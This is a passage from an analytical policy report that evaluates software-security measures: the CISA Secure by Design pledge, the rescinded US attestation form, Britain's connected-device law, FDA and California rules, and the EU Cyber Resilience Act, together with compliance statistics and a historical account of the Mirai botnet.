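The companies' lobbying is indirect evidence that the campaign had some effect, since they would have had little reason to oppose it if it put no pressure on them. It also shows how weak a voluntary programme is once the government loses interest. A person familiar with the project told Cybersecurity Dive that companies "will clap back" if CISA promotes the pledge again, and that the agency might renew the pledge with so few resources that the programme would in effect close.

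CyberScoop's *Multiple top CISA officials behind 'Secure by Design' resign* quotes CISA's acting director, Bridget Bean, as saying that the agency's commitment to the principles was "steadfast", although its approach would evolve. But Federal News Network's *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships* (2025) reports that by June 2025 more than a third of CISA's workforce had left, and much of its work with industry had stopped after the homeland security secretary ended an important partnership council. In *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*, Geller (2026) wrote in October that the agency was still recovering from the cuts.

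The pledge never formally ended. CISA still publishes the list of signatories, which grew by more than 60 names after Lord and Zabierek resigned, and its August 2026 review repeats the argument for secure design. But the effort to check whether companies were keeping their promises appears to have stopped. Zabierek and Lord have since taken up some of that work outside government through the Software Safety Institute, a nonprofit they launched in November 2026 that aims, among other things, to measure the state of software security.

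### The attestation form

The federal purchasing rule had more legal force than the pledge. It grew out of the SolarWinds attack of 2020, which reached government agencies. President Biden issued an executive order on cybersecurity in May 2021, and NIST then published its Secure Software Development Framework, which lists practices in four groups: preparing staff and tools, protecting code from tampering, producing software with few flaws, and responding to the flaws that remain. The framework describes what software makers should achieve and mostly lets them choose the methods.

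In September 2022 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) made part of the framework a condition of sale. Its memorandum M-22-18 told agencies to obtain a self-attestation from a software maker before using its product. According to MeriTalk, the government approved a standard form 18 months later, in March 2024, and CISA opened an online repository for the signed forms later that month. A maker that could not confirm that it followed every practice could still sell to an agency that accepted its plan for catching up.

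Suppliers could sign the form without providing evidence. The main deterrent against signing falsely was the False Claims Act, which depends on somebody discovering the lie, usually an employee or an investigator after a breach. In January 2025, in his last days in office, President Biden issued an executive order calling for contract rules that would require suppliers to send CISA evidence with their forms. CISA would examine a sample, and the government would publish the results and could refer failures to the Justice Department. President Trump's order of June 2025 removed these provisions before they took effect, so the government never found out how many of the signed statements were true.

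OMB cancelled the rest of the rule on 23 January 2026 with memorandum M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026). In it, OMB director Russell Vought called the old requirements "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" that put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also objected that they had discouraged agencies from setting requirements to suit their own needs and had ignored insecure hardware. Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware and assess the risks. They may still use the form or ask suppliers for a list of a product's components, but they no longer have to.

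### Was the rule "unproven and burdensome"?

Steve Lipner, who helped create Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle, now leads SAFECode, an industry group that promotes secure development. SAFECode replied that it "didn't find the attestation especially burdensome". A company with a mature security programme would almost certainly be following the practices already and would only have to confirm this on the form. SAFECode's main concern had been that the form covered too little of NIST's framework.

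SAFECode also argued that a single form saved work, because a maker could sign once for the whole government and agencies did not need scarce software experts to write their own requirements. If each agency now writes a different form, suppliers will spend more time on paperwork than before. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* warns contractors that they will have to follow individual agencies' requirements. The rescission will reduce the burden only if most agencies ask for little or nothing.

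SAFECode has the better argument about burden. Vought's memorandum doesn't estimate what the forms cost, and an industry group has little reason to understate its members' costs. But SAFECode's reply refers to companies with mature programmes, and a small supplier without one might have had to spend a great deal before it could honestly sign. *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, adds that the requirement had created some uncertainty for contractors.

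But if SAFECode's defence is right and good makers could sign easily because they already followed the practices, the form did not change how they built software. Any improvement had to come from makers that were not following the practices. Those makers could make an expensive change, admit the gap and risk losing a sale, or sign a false statement that nobody was likely to check. If the industry as a whole spent little to comply, the form can't have changed much.

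"Unproven" is a fair description of the rule. Nobody seems to have measured whether it led suppliers to change their practices or whether their products had fewer flaws as a result. There was also little time for evidence to accumulate, since only 22 months passed between the form's approval and its cancellation. A supplier that began to improve in 2024 might not have released much new software by then.

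The government was nevertheless in a good position to test the rule. CISA's repository could have shown which makers signed, when they signed and which of them needed a plan to catch up. Researchers could have scanned those makers' products before and after, along with similar products from makers that did not sell to the government. OMB ended the rule for lack of proof without trying such a study, and the policy that replaced it is just as unproven.

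Agencies may now decide whether to require the form, so some will presumably keep it and others will drop it. Comparing the two groups would reveal little about the form's effect, because most suppliers sell the same product to every agency.

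## What have the product-security laws already in force achieved?

Three laws give governments more power over makers than the American pledge or the attestation form did. California's law has applied to connected devices since January 2020, a US federal law has applied to new medical devices since 2023, and a British law has applied to consumer devices since 29 April 2024. Most of the evidence on compliance comes from Britain.

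### How default passwords built a botnet

The British law's best-known rule bans universal default passwords, such as "admin". Mirai, a malicious program that appeared in 2016, used such passwords to infect cameras, video recorders and home routers. An infected device contacted random internet addresses to find machines that accepted remote logins through Telnet, an old system for controlling a computer by typed commands. When it found one, it tried combinations from a list of about 60 factory user names and passwords. If a combination worked, the device sent the details to the attackers' server. The server then installed Mirai on the new machine, which began searching too.

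Mirai controlled about 600,000 devices at its peak. Criminals used this network, called a botnet, to send targets more traffic than they could handle. In October 2016 they attacked Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and many people could not reach Twitter or Netflix for hours. The hijacked cameras mostly kept working, so their owners had little reason to notice. Like the bank customers in the MOVEit breach, the people who suffered had not chosen the insecure product.

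A list of 60 passwords is useless if every device has its own random password, but a ban on default passwords does not fix flaws in network services. *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a survey for Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), cites a finding by the security company Kaspersky that attackers mostly infect such devices by exploiting those flaws or cracking weak passwords.

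### What the British law requires

The official guidance, the UK Government's *Regulations*, sets out three requirements. Manufacturers may not use universal or easily guessable default passwords. They must publish how to report security problems and state the minimum period for which they will provide security updates. The government took these requirements from the 13 guidelines in a voluntary 2018 code. The law exempts medical devices, smart meters and most laptops, among other products. It also places duties on importers and retailers, and fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

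Only the password rule directly changes the device. The other two rules require the maker to publish information, and the law sets no minimum support period. The Sunday Post reported that Candy and Hoover promised two years of updates from purchase for their washing machines, although a washing machine lasts about 11 years. Bosch and Miele offered ten years of support for tumble dryers, while Beko offered one. Buyers who see these figures can choose a product with longer support, but a maker can comply with the law by stating that it will end support early.

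### How many makers complied?

Researchers conducted the government's survey between November 2023 and April 2024, before the law took effect, so it serves as a baseline. They identified 394 manufacturers, but only 33 took part, partly because some companies feared the consequences of admitting that they did not comply. Seventeen of the 33 already met the password rule for all their products, 19 had a contact for reporting flaws, and nine stated a support period.

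Makers that agree to answer such a survey are probably better prepared than the rest. DSIT's researchers checked public information on 70 companies and found evidence of a reporting contact for only 24 (34%), whereas 58% of survey respondents claimed to have one. Of the 31 respondents who described what they had done or planned to do to comply, 21 mentioned legal advice and 16 mentioned outside testing.

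In the first figures from after the deadline, SafeShark, a testing laboratory, said that 92 of 124 products (74%) failed to meet the requirements, according to Advanced Television's *Huge non-compliant rates in connected devices* (2024). SafeShark sells compliance testing, so it had an interest in finding failures. It also checked all the products within 24 hours in the week the law took effect, according to Vigilance Security Magazine, so it probably looked mainly at websites and documents. Only 41% of the makers' websites explained how to report a flaw, and only a quarter of the product pages gave a support date. These results show that many makers missed the deadline, but they don't show how many devices had bad passwords.

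After the law took effect, the consumer group Which? contacted 128 brands twice and searched their websites. In *How long will your smart tech last?*, Which? judged that 76 brands (59%) had a compliant support policy and 23 had an unclear one. It found no policy for the other 29 (23%), which did not reply. Several companies changed their policies, or began to, after Which? contacted them, so at least some of the failures were easy to correct once somebody checked.

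Before the law took effect, 58% of brands had given no answer, refused to comment or had no policy, according to Which?'s *Big brands leave consumers in the dark over smart product updates*. That was more than double the figure for 2022, which must therefore have been below 29%. The later fall to 23% is a small improvement on 2022, even though it is a large drop from 58%. The 58% may be a misleading baseline, because some brands may have stayed silent in the months before the deadline while they were still deciding on a policy.

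The evidence is weakest for the password rule, which matters most for stopping another Mirai. *Am I Just Dumb?* (2026) cites a study of 270 consumer devices in which researchers could obtain manuals for 170. Manuals for about eight of those 170 devices (4.7%) described a default password. A manual may omit a device's default password, and no comparable figure exists from before the law. Default passwords on new devices may now be rare, but we can't tell from these figures whether the law made them so.

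### Did the law speed up the adoption of disclosure policies?

The longest record covers disclosure policies. The consultancy Copper Horse has counted them each year since 2018 for the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest count.

| Year | Makers with a disclosure policy |
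|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% |
| 2019 | 13.3% |
| 2020 | 18.9% |
| 2021 | 21.6% |
| 2022 | 27.1% |
| 2023 | 24.0% |
| 2024 | 35.6% |
| 2025 | 40.5% |

The share jumped by 11.6 percentage points in 2024, the year the British law took effect, after rising by an average of about 4.4 points a year between 2018 and 2022. It then rose by 4.9 points in 2025, close to the old pace. Whether the law made a lasting difference depends on where the comparison starts:

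- From 2022: 27.1 + (3 × 4.35) = 40.2% expected in 2025, almost exactly the actual figure
- From 2023: 24.0 + (2 × 4.35) = 32.7% expected in 2025, about 8 points below the actual figure

The 2023 figure fell because Copper Horse greatly enlarged its sample that year, probably adding less prominent makers. That makes 2022 a poor match for the later years, but an estimate based on 2023 alone would rest on a single data point. We can say at most that the effect was somewhere between zero and 8 points. The law may also have contributed to the trend before 2024, because the British government had published its code in 2018 and passed the Act in 2022.

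Panesar and colleagues also applied a stricter test, closer to the British rule, which a maker passes only if it publishes a policy and says when a researcher can expect a reply or a fix. The number passing more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, then rose from 97 of 458 makers in 2024 to 136 of 491 in 2025. Some of the new policies name the British law. This is good evidence that the law changed what some makers publish, though 72% of makers worldwide still failed the test more than a year after the deadline. That figure doesn't measure how many makers broke the law, because not all of them sell in Britain.

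Comparing shops comes closer to testing the law, because British retailers also have legal duties. Copper Horse counted how many makers of each shop's most popular connected products had a policy.

| Shops | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 55 of 75 (73%) | 70 of 81 (86%) | +13 points |
| EU | 43 of 70 (61%) | 58 of 75 (77%) | +16 points |
| US | 29 of 64 (45%) | 35 of 45 (78%) | +32 points |

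British shops had the highest share in both years, and three chains, Currys, John Lewis and Argos, reached 100% in 2025. The share on Amazon's British site was only 60%. The gap between Britain and the other markets narrowed, partly because Copper Horse examined at most 15 makers per shop in 2025, after examining 29 at Walmart in 2024, so the later American sample contains fewer obscure brands. Also, a maker that puts a policy on its website for British customers has published it for everyone else too. The gap could therefore have narrowed whether the British law worked well worldwide or did little.

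Among makers of connected equipment for businesses, which Copper Horse tracks separately, 92% had a vulnerability disclosure policy even though no consumer law required one. Business customers often have security staff who ask for such a policy. Because people buying a smart kettle have no such staff, the law may be making up for the lack of pressure from customers.

### What is behind the policy?

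A disclosure policy protects customers only if somebody reads the reports and fixes the flaws. The barbecue maker Weber appears to have adopted its policy because of the British law. HackerOne, which handles its reports, scored Weber 33% for responding within the recommended times. The exercise-bike maker Peloton scored 11%. Tefal printed the address of its policy in product manuals, but by 2025 the link led to an error page.

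The results for individual companies also show how little a policy reveals about a device. Hangzhou XiongMai, a Chinese company whose components were in many of the cameras that Mirai hijacked, passes both parts of Copper Horse's test. Apple, Amazon and Sony pass only the first part, because their policies lack the required information about timing. This does not show that a XiongMai camera is safer than an iPhone. Panesar and colleagues call a missing policy an "insecurity canary", which makes sense because a maker that offers no way to report a flaw probably handles flaws badly. But having a policy is much weaker evidence that a maker handles them well.

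The new policies may still have led makers to fix more flaws, a benefit these counts would not capture. Measuring it would require the number of reports makers received through the new channels and the time they took to issue patches. These figures are public for only a few companies.

### Enforcement without penalties

The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), which enforces Britain's connected-product law, can order a maker to comply, stop sales, recall products and impose fines. Its six-monthly lists of formal actions for April 2024 to March 2026 contain none under that law. The lists do include actions under other laws, such as an order for a stove maker to hand over technical documents, the prosecution of a yacht builder over imported timber, and action in October 2025 against a supplier of network cable because of how the cable behaved in a fire.

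The *Delivery Report 2025/26* from OPSS, the regulator, records more than 100 product assessments and checks of over 200 disclosure policies in that year. Staff bought smart locks, plugs, thermostats and children's products, tested them against the three requirements, and helped companies correct the failures they found. OPSS said this work was "building evidence for future enforcement" and had produced a clearer baseline of compliance, but its account of the work doesn't include the share of products that failed.

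That omission is hard to justify, because OPSS was much more open about safety glass in the same report. It said that it had inspected 28 glass makers without warning, that none could at first provide a compliant declaration of performance, and that it had issued nine notices banning sales. By the time it published the results, companies had completed 88% of the corrective actions. Equivalent figures for connected devices would let outsiders tell whether private advice was working. Advice may well be the right response to a small company that has misunderstood a new rule, but Which? publicly named large brands as apparent lawbreakers in 2024.

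A shortage of money may be part of the explanation. In a response to an OPSS consultation, Which? described British product-safety enforcement in general as "inadequately resourced". OPSS also has to deal with products that pose fire risks or choking hazards to babies, and a regulator that ranks cases by the risk of injury will tend to give a missing web page low priority.

The British government has begun an interim review of the law. In August 2026 the IoT Security Foundation invited companies to discuss it with officials, who wanted to hear about costs, difficulties, effects on businesses and consumers, and how Britain should respond to the EU's wider law. No findings appear to have been published yet. Companies can report what they spent, but they are badly placed to judge whether fewer of their customers' devices were hijacked. Australia has already adopted rules that closely follow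 the British ones, covering devices made from 4 March 2026, according to the Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement* (2025).

### California and medical devices

California required much the same thing about passwords four years before Britain. Its law requires makers to give connected devices "reasonable" security features suited to what the device does and the information it handles. If people can log in to a device from outside their home network, the maker can comply by giving each unit a unique password or by making the owner set up a new login before first use. "Reasonable" could cover far more than passwords, but courts have given makers little guidance on what else it means. Customers can't sue under the law. Only government lawyers, such as the state's attorney general, can enforce it, and they don't appear to have brought a public case.

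The law may have had an effect despite the absence of cases. Few makers would design a separate camera for California, so a maker that changed its passwords to comply probably changed them everywhere. But makers had other reasons to change them, since European standards-setters adopted a similar password rule in 2020 and Mirai had already embarrassed the industry. Nobody seems to have surveyed devices before and after January 2020 in a way that would separate the law's effect from these other causes.

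Of the three laws, the US law on medical devices gives its regulator the strongest position, because a maker must satisfy the regulator before selling a device. Since March 2023, a company applying to sell a new internet-capable device has had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, including a way for outsiders to report them. The company must also show that its development process gives reasonable assurance of security, promise to supply patches, and list the device's software components. The FDA generally did not refuse applications on these grounds before October 2023.

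A company that would lose months of sales if the FDA rejected its application has a much stronger reason to comply than one that might receive a letter from OPSS. The FDA's requirements also cover how the maker builds and maintains the device, not just what it publishes. But the FDA does not routinely publish how many applications it has delayed or refused over security, so outsiders can't tell how often it uses this power, or whether makers respond by redesigning insecure devices or by hiring consultants to write better applications for the same devices.

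The law also does not apply to most equipment already in hospitals. In January 2025 CISA and the FDA warned about a patient monitor made by the Chinese company Contec, which could send patients' data to a fixed internet address and accept files from it. The monitor went on sale before the law, and the FDA knew of no injuries. Hospitals often keep such machines for a decade or more, so even a perfect review of new devices would take years to make most wards safer.

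### Have attacks on devices fallen?

The same delay affects consumer devices. Which? put the average life of a smart television at almost seven years. If every set lasted seven years and sales were steady, British households would have bought only about 37% of their current sets since the law took effect (2.6 years ÷ 7). For washing machines that last 11 years, the share would be 24%. *Am I Infected?* (2025), a study of a Japanese service that checks home networks for security risks, found 42 models from 2007 to 2016 that their makers no longer supported. Users warned about an unsupported device often dealt with it, but those warned about an open Telnet connection, the kind Mirai used, seldom did.

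The available figures don't show a fall in attacks. Kaspersky found that attacks on connected devices doubled between 2020 and 2021, just after California's law took effect. In 2025 a botnet called Aisuru, built partly on Mirai's published code, flooded targets with nearly 30 terabits of data per second, compared with about one terabit in the largest attacks of 2016. This growth partly reflects faster home connections and more devices, so it doesn't show that the laws failed. But Aisuru's operators spread it largely by exploiting flaws in routers and cameras, which a ban on default passwords cannot prevent.

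A national law also has limited effect on botnets, because a hijacked camera in Brazil can attack a website in Britain. The British rules would noticeably reduce such attacks only if makers also applied them to devices sold elsewhere. No government appears to publish infection rates by country and year of sale, which could show whether devices made since the rules took effect are harder to hijack.

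## What has the EU Cyber Resilience Act changed so far?

Most of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act does not apply yet. It goes much further than the British law on connected devices. It covers business software as well as consumer gadgets, and it regulates how makers design and maintain a product, not just its passwords and published policies.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The Act enters into force |
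| 11 June 2026 | Rules for appointing independent assessment bodies |
| 11 September 2026 | Makers' duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | Duties on design, fixing flaws, support periods and conformity assessment |

The design duties therefore have no results to judge yet. If the Act has made any products safer so far, it would have to be because manufacturers prepared early, and nobody appears to have published evidence that manufacturers have redesigned or withdrawn products because of it.

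### Which products does it cover, and who checks them?

The Act (Regulation 2024/2847) applies to hardware and software on the EU market that can connect to a device or network. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives baby monitors, smartwatches, apps and computer programs as examples. An American or Chinese company that sells in the EU has the same duties as a European one.

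The Act also covers remote services that a product needs in order to work, such as the server behind a camera's app. It generally doesn't cover other cloud services. It would cover MOVEit Transfer, which customers install on their own servers, but probably not a file-transfer service that customers use only through a browser. It exempts medical devices and cars, which have their own rules, and products made exclusively for defence.

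How much outside checking a product needs depends on its class.

| Class | Examples | Who assesses the product |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Photo editors, smart kettles | The maker |
| Important, class I | Home routers, browsers, operating systems, password managers | The maker, if it fully applies a recognised standard; otherwise an independent body |
| Important, class II | Firewalls, software that runs virtual machines | An independent body |
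| Critical | Smartcards, smart-meter gateways | An independent body, or a European certification scheme if the Commission requires one |

The Commission expected about 90% of products to fall into the ordinary class, so for most of the market the Act relies on makers to assess themselves, as the US attestation form did. Unlike the form, the Act requires makers to keep a technical file supporting their claims, and regulators can demand the file, test the product and order its withdrawal. Breaches of the main security and reporting duties carry the maximum fine of €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. Lesser breaches carry lower maximums, down to €5 million or 1% of turnover for giving the authorities misleading information.

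### A home router under the Act

A company designing a home router to sell in 2028 has to begin with a risk assessment that considers how people will actually use it. Most households never change a router's settings, and attackers anywhere on the internet can try to reach the router.

The company uses this assessment to decide how to apply the Act's list of security requirements. *CRA umsetzen* (Roith, 2025), a guide for makers, covers 13 of them, numbered 2a to 2m. The router must go on sale without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. It must protect data, expose as little as possible to attackers, and be able to receive security updates, which will normally install automatically unless the owner opts out. If the company thinks a requirement doesn't apply, it has to write down why.

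A router that accepted Telnet logins from the internet with a shared factory password, the weakness Mirai exploited, would clearly fail the Act's requirements. An undiscovered buffer overflow would not automatically breach them, because the Act requires security appropriate to the risks, not perfection. Regulators will have to decide how much care is enough, but a manufacturer would find it hard to defend leaving out an easy, well-known protection, such as prepared statements for database commands.

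Much of a router's software comes from other people, such as the developers of Linux. The company must choose these components carefully and keep a machine-readable list of at least the main ones. If it finds a flaw in one, it must tell the component's maintainer.

The company must then set a support period of at least five years, or longer if people are likely to use the router for longer. The period can be shorter only if a product is expected to be in use for less than five years. The company must also tell buyers the month and year in which support ends. Beko provides one year of updates for its tumble dryers, which British law allows, but that would not be enough for a connected model sold in the EU from December 2027.

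Because routers are in class I, the company can assess its own product only if it fully applies a recognised standard, such as a harmonised European one. Otherwise, an independent body must examine the design or audit the company's quality system. The company then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the router. Until now, shoppers have mostly taken this mark to mean that a product meets rules on things like electrical safety.

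After the sale, the company must test the router regularly, fix vulnerabilities without delay and supply the patches free. Where possible, it must separate security patches from new features, so that owners can install a fix without also accepting a redesigned menu. It must also maintain a vulnerability disclosure policy and publish details of flaws once it has patched them.

These duties apply to each individual router, so a unit of an old design must comply if it first goes on the market in 2028. A unit already on the market before the deadline need not comply unless someone substantially modifies it.

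### The reporting duty since September 2026

Makers now have to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting a product's security through a website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used it. A flaw that a maker finds in its own audit does not count unless someone has exploited it. *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) gives an example of a severe incident in which attackers break into a maker's store of device software and add malicious code that then reaches customers.

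According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of an exploited vulnerability or severe incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month of the 72-hour notification for an incident. The reports go to ENISA and to the incident response team of one member state, which normally passes them to the other countries where the product is available.

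If the Act's reporting rules had applied during the MOVEit attack, European authorities might have known about it about two days before the public did. Progress Software discovered the attack on the evening of 28 May 2023 and published its advisory on 31 May. It would have had to send an early warning by the evening of 29 May and a fuller notification by the evening of 31 May. The early warning could have helped authorities tell hospitals or banks to disconnect the program, but Clop had already begun stealing data.

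The reporting duty also covers products sold before the Act applies in full, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a guide by the law firm Hogan Lovells. If attackers exploit a flaw in a router sold in 2022, its maker must tell the authorities and the affected users, but the Act does not require it to issue a patch. The same will be true of most routers already in people's homes until their owners replace them.

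ENISA opened the reporting platform on time, but published its web address and user manual only the day before, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, an unofficial guide to the law. Markovic (2026) notes in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that manufacturers have to fill in a web form for each event because the first version cannot receive automated reports. The site launched only in English, and ENISA has postponed voluntary reporting of other flaws and near misses to a later phase. It released version 1.3 on 4 November.

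ENISA's public pages don't include a count of notifications. A count would be hard to interpret anyway, since an increase could reflect more attacks, better detection or better compliance. VulnCheck's list of exploited vulnerabilities, which grew by about 80 a month in the first half of 2026, is a rough benchmark. Some of those vulnerabilities are in products the Act doesn't cover, and a single flaw in a shared component could lead several makers to report. But if ENISA were receiving only five or ten reports a month, makers would probably be missing attacks or not reporting them.

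The reporting duty starts when a maker becomes aware of an attack, so a maker that never looks for attacks has less to report. Few reports from a company could therefore mean that its products are secure or that it isn't looking for attacks.

### Are makers, standards and assessors ready?

The day before reporting under the Act began, Bitkom's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a press release from the German digital industry association, reported that only three in ten companies were prepared. This is a poor sign for a law the EU had adopted almost two years earlier. But the companies judged their own preparedness, and one without a procedure for filing reports may still make secure routers.

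The technical standards matter more for 2027. The Commission has asked European standards bodies for 41 of them, some general and some for particular products. *CRA-Normen werden konkret* (Roith, 2026) described progress in August on several documents, including the draft European standard prEN 40000-1-3. Manufacturers can use a draft to prepare, but they gain the legal benefit only from a finished standard that the Commission has formally recognised.

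The router company can assess its own product if the standard for routers is ready. Otherwise, it and its competitors will probably all need an independent body to assess their products at about the same time. The Act asks member states to try to have enough of these bodies by 11 December 2026, a year before the design duties start.

Germany, the EU's largest economy, is behind in implementing the Act. The rules on appointing assessment bodies took effect on 11 June 2026. In its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/2847* (2026), the German government asked for the implementing bill to be treated as especially urgent to avert EU legal action. By 1 November, the bill was still a draft and two of the Act's deadlines had passed, according to Seyfferth's *Cyberresilienz-Gesetz* (2026). The bill would give 141 posts to the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI),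 which is to enforce the Act in Germany. It would also let the BSI evaluate and monitor testing bodies itself if there is a bottleneck, according to heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act*.

In its first review of the reporting duty, the German government found that the reporting process was working but that problems remained with testing bodies and capacity (heise online, *Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). If those problems last into late 2027, a company with a secure router might be unable to sell it legally. Governments would then face pressure to postpone the deadline or approve products with little scrutiny, and either would weaken the Act before anybody could measure its effect.

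The date has held so far, with ENISA's guidance of mid-October 2026 still giving December 2027. Some companies want changes, and a November press release, *Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) verschlanken / Mittelständische Unternehmen entlasten* (2026), called for a slimmer Act to relieve medium-sized firms. The Commission's narrower simplification plan of November 2025 proposed a single entry point for reporting incidents under several EU laws, which would reduce paperwork without changing what makers must build.

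### What the Commission predicted

When the Commission proposed the Act in 2022, it estimated that makers would spend up to about €29 billion on compliance, or about 2% of the market's €1,485 billion turnover. It predicted that the Act would reduce businesses' losses from security incidents by €180 billion to €290 billion a year.

On these figures, the Act's benefits would far exceed its costs. Even if makers had to spend the full €29 billion every year, the Act would break even by achieving 16% of the lower estimate of its benefits (29 ÷ 180). The law could therefore be worth proposing even if the Commission greatly overestimated the benefits.

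But the prediction assumes that makers will respond to the duty with better design, and there was little evidence for that in 2022 and there is little now. It also assumes that better design will prevent a large share of losses, but the evidence for that concerns flaws and insurance claims, not losses across a whole economy. The starting figures are doubtful too. The proposal cited an estimate that cybercrime cost the world €5.5 trillion in 2021, which would be roughly 6% of world output that year.

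The costs may also be higher than the Commission estimated. Its proposal would have required support for five years or the product's expected lifetime, whichever was shorter, but the final Act made five years the minimum for most products. The Commission also made its estimate before AI tools began finding thousands of old flaws, each of which someone must assess and perhaps fix during the extra years of support.

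### Small firms and open-source projects

The German chambers of commerce (DIHK) support the Act's aim but warn that complying will take considerable organisational, technical and financial effort, especially for small and medium-sized companies. Fixed compliance costs do weigh more heavily on companies that sell fewer units. If assessing and documenting a product costs €50,000, a company that sells a million units pays five cents per unit, while one that sells a thousand pays €50. Some small makers may leave the market, and their customers may move to large makers whose products aren't necessarily safer.

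The EU has softened the rules somewhat for small companies. They can use a simpler form of technical documentation, and authorities cannot fine them for missing the 24-hour deadline. In Germany, the BSI is to offer training and a laboratory where makers can try out the requirements. The one-time cost of about €10 million also covers the work of approving testing bodies. But as Seyfferth noticed, the German bill lists the cost to companies as zero, presumably because the EU law, not the bill, imposes those costs, so the bill is little help to a small company looking for an official estimate of its own costs.

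A fuller exemption for small firms would be a mistake, though, because attackers can add a camera from a ten-person company to a botnet as easily as one from Sony. Help with paperwork and testing addresses the unfair part of the burden and leaves the security requirements in place.

Open-source developers worried that the law would treat volunteers who share code for free as manufacturers. The final Act mostly avoids this by exempting free software that nobody supplies as part of a business. Foundations and similar bodies that support software for commercial use, which the Act calls "stewards", have lighter duties and cannot be fined. A company that puts an open-source component into a product, such as a router, is responsible for the whole product.

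The Act may still affect volunteer maintainers. Thousands of companies will want assurance about the same components, and many will probably ask the maintainers for it. Answering questionnaires would take time that maintainers could spend fixing flaws. But the Act also requires a company that finds a flaw in a component to report it to the maintainer and share any fix it has written, so projects like curl will gain if companies send working fixes.

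### Should governments learn of unpatched flaws?

In October 2023, more than 50 security specialists, including the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, signed an open letter against the 24-hour reporting rule. They argued that it would give dozens of government agencies access to a running list of unpatched flaws, which spies could steal and governments could use for surveillance. Since 2021, China has required makers to report vulnerabilities to a ministry within 48 hours, and security researchers have raised the same fear about that rule.

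Unlike the Chinese rule, the Act requires European makers to report only flaws that attackers are already using. The early warning contains little technical detail. In exceptional circumstances the national team that receives a report can delay sharing it, and a maker can mark a report so that ENISA at first sees only part of it. These limits make the reports much less useful to anyone who steals them.

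They do less about a government that wants to exploit a flaw itself, because one national team always receives the notification. One group of attackers may also be using a flaw that thousands of others would like to know about. The danger is real but fairly small, and it must be weighed against the benefit of warning potential victims a day or two earlier. ENISA could publish, without revealing any flaw, whether authorities actually use the reports to warn people.

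Makers may also hesitate to report because a report can draw attention to a badly built product. The Act protects a maker from increased liability for the mere act of reporting, but national teams share some information with the regulators. ZVEI (2026), the German electrical and digital industry association, objected that the BSI would both receive reports and police makers, and asked for a clear separation between those roles. A maker that fears an inspection might take a narrow view of what counts as "reliable evidence" of an attack.

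### Can the rules cope with AI-driven discovery?

The reporting duty itself should remain fairly manageable. Attackers exploit only a small share of known flaws, and a flaw that an AI tool finds doesn't need a report unless somebody exploits it. The workload would grow sharply only if attackers began exploiting many more of these flaws, as Google's researchers think they have started to do.

The design duties will be harder to apply. Suppose a router company runs an AI tool a week before launch and finds 300 flaws, 40 of them exploitable. The Act bars it from selling a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities, so it must fix the 40 or delay the launch. A competitor that never ran the tool would not know about such flaws in its own product and could launch on time. The Act limits this advantage by requiring regular and effective tests, but it does not specify which tools a maker must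 use. Unless standards or regulators set a minimum for testing and raise it as the tools improve, companies will benefit from not looking for flaws.

On balance, the rise in AI-driven vulnerability discovery strengthens the case for the Act. Attackers can run similar tools on a router whose maker has stopped supporting it, and the owner's only protection is then to replace it. A five-year minimum for support becomes more valuable as old flaws become easier to find, though also more expensive to provide.

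### How to test the Act after 2027

Researchers need to start collecting data before the design duties begin. Most usefully, they could buy a sample of routers and other products in 2027 and keep copies of their software. In 2029 they could buy the equivalent new products and scan both sets with the same tools, so that better scanners would not distort the comparison. They should also record each product's default settings and the date its support ends, which are easy to check.

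A comparison group is harder to find. Wi-Fi routers are a poor choice for measuring the Act's full effect, because another set of EU security rules has applied to internet-connected radio equipment since August 2025. Those rules don't cover business software, so researchers could instead compare business programs that customers install, which the Act covers, with similar programs that makers offer only as cloud services. But many companies sell both and may improve them together, which would make the comparison understate the Act's effect.

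If the number of flaws fell much more in firewalls, which need independent assessment, than in similar products that makers assess themselves, independent assessment would probably be worth its cost.

ENISA's platform will have collected 15 months of reports when the design duties start. To be useful for testing the effect of those duties, the figures would need to show when the maker put the affected product on the market, its class and roughly how many customers use it. Otherwise a rise in attacks on routers sold in 2022 could hide an improvement in routers sold in 2028. The law requires ENISA to write a report on trends every two years, the first by September 2028, but the report goes to a group of national officials, and only the relevant parts go into ENISA's wider report on the state of cybersecurity (European Union, 2024).

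National regulators could fill much of the gap by testing a random sample of products each year and publishing the share that fail. They would need to start in 2027, while failing is still legal, because a failure rate from 2028 alone would not show what the Act had changed.

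## Has legal liability for insecure software actually shifted?

Fines under the Cyber Resilience Act go to governments, so people whose files are stolen have to sue the maker for compensation, and they have seldom won. As The New Republic's *Bad Code* recounts, American courts let makers disclaim almost all liability for defects, although early commentators on the software industry had expected a "catastrophic" wave of lawsuits.

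### Why makers have rarely paid

Customers usually have to accept a licence before installing a program. The licence typically provides the software "as is" and limits any claim to roughly what the customer paid. A hospital that pays $20,000 a year for a file-transfer program might therefore recover about $20,000 after a breach that cost it millions.

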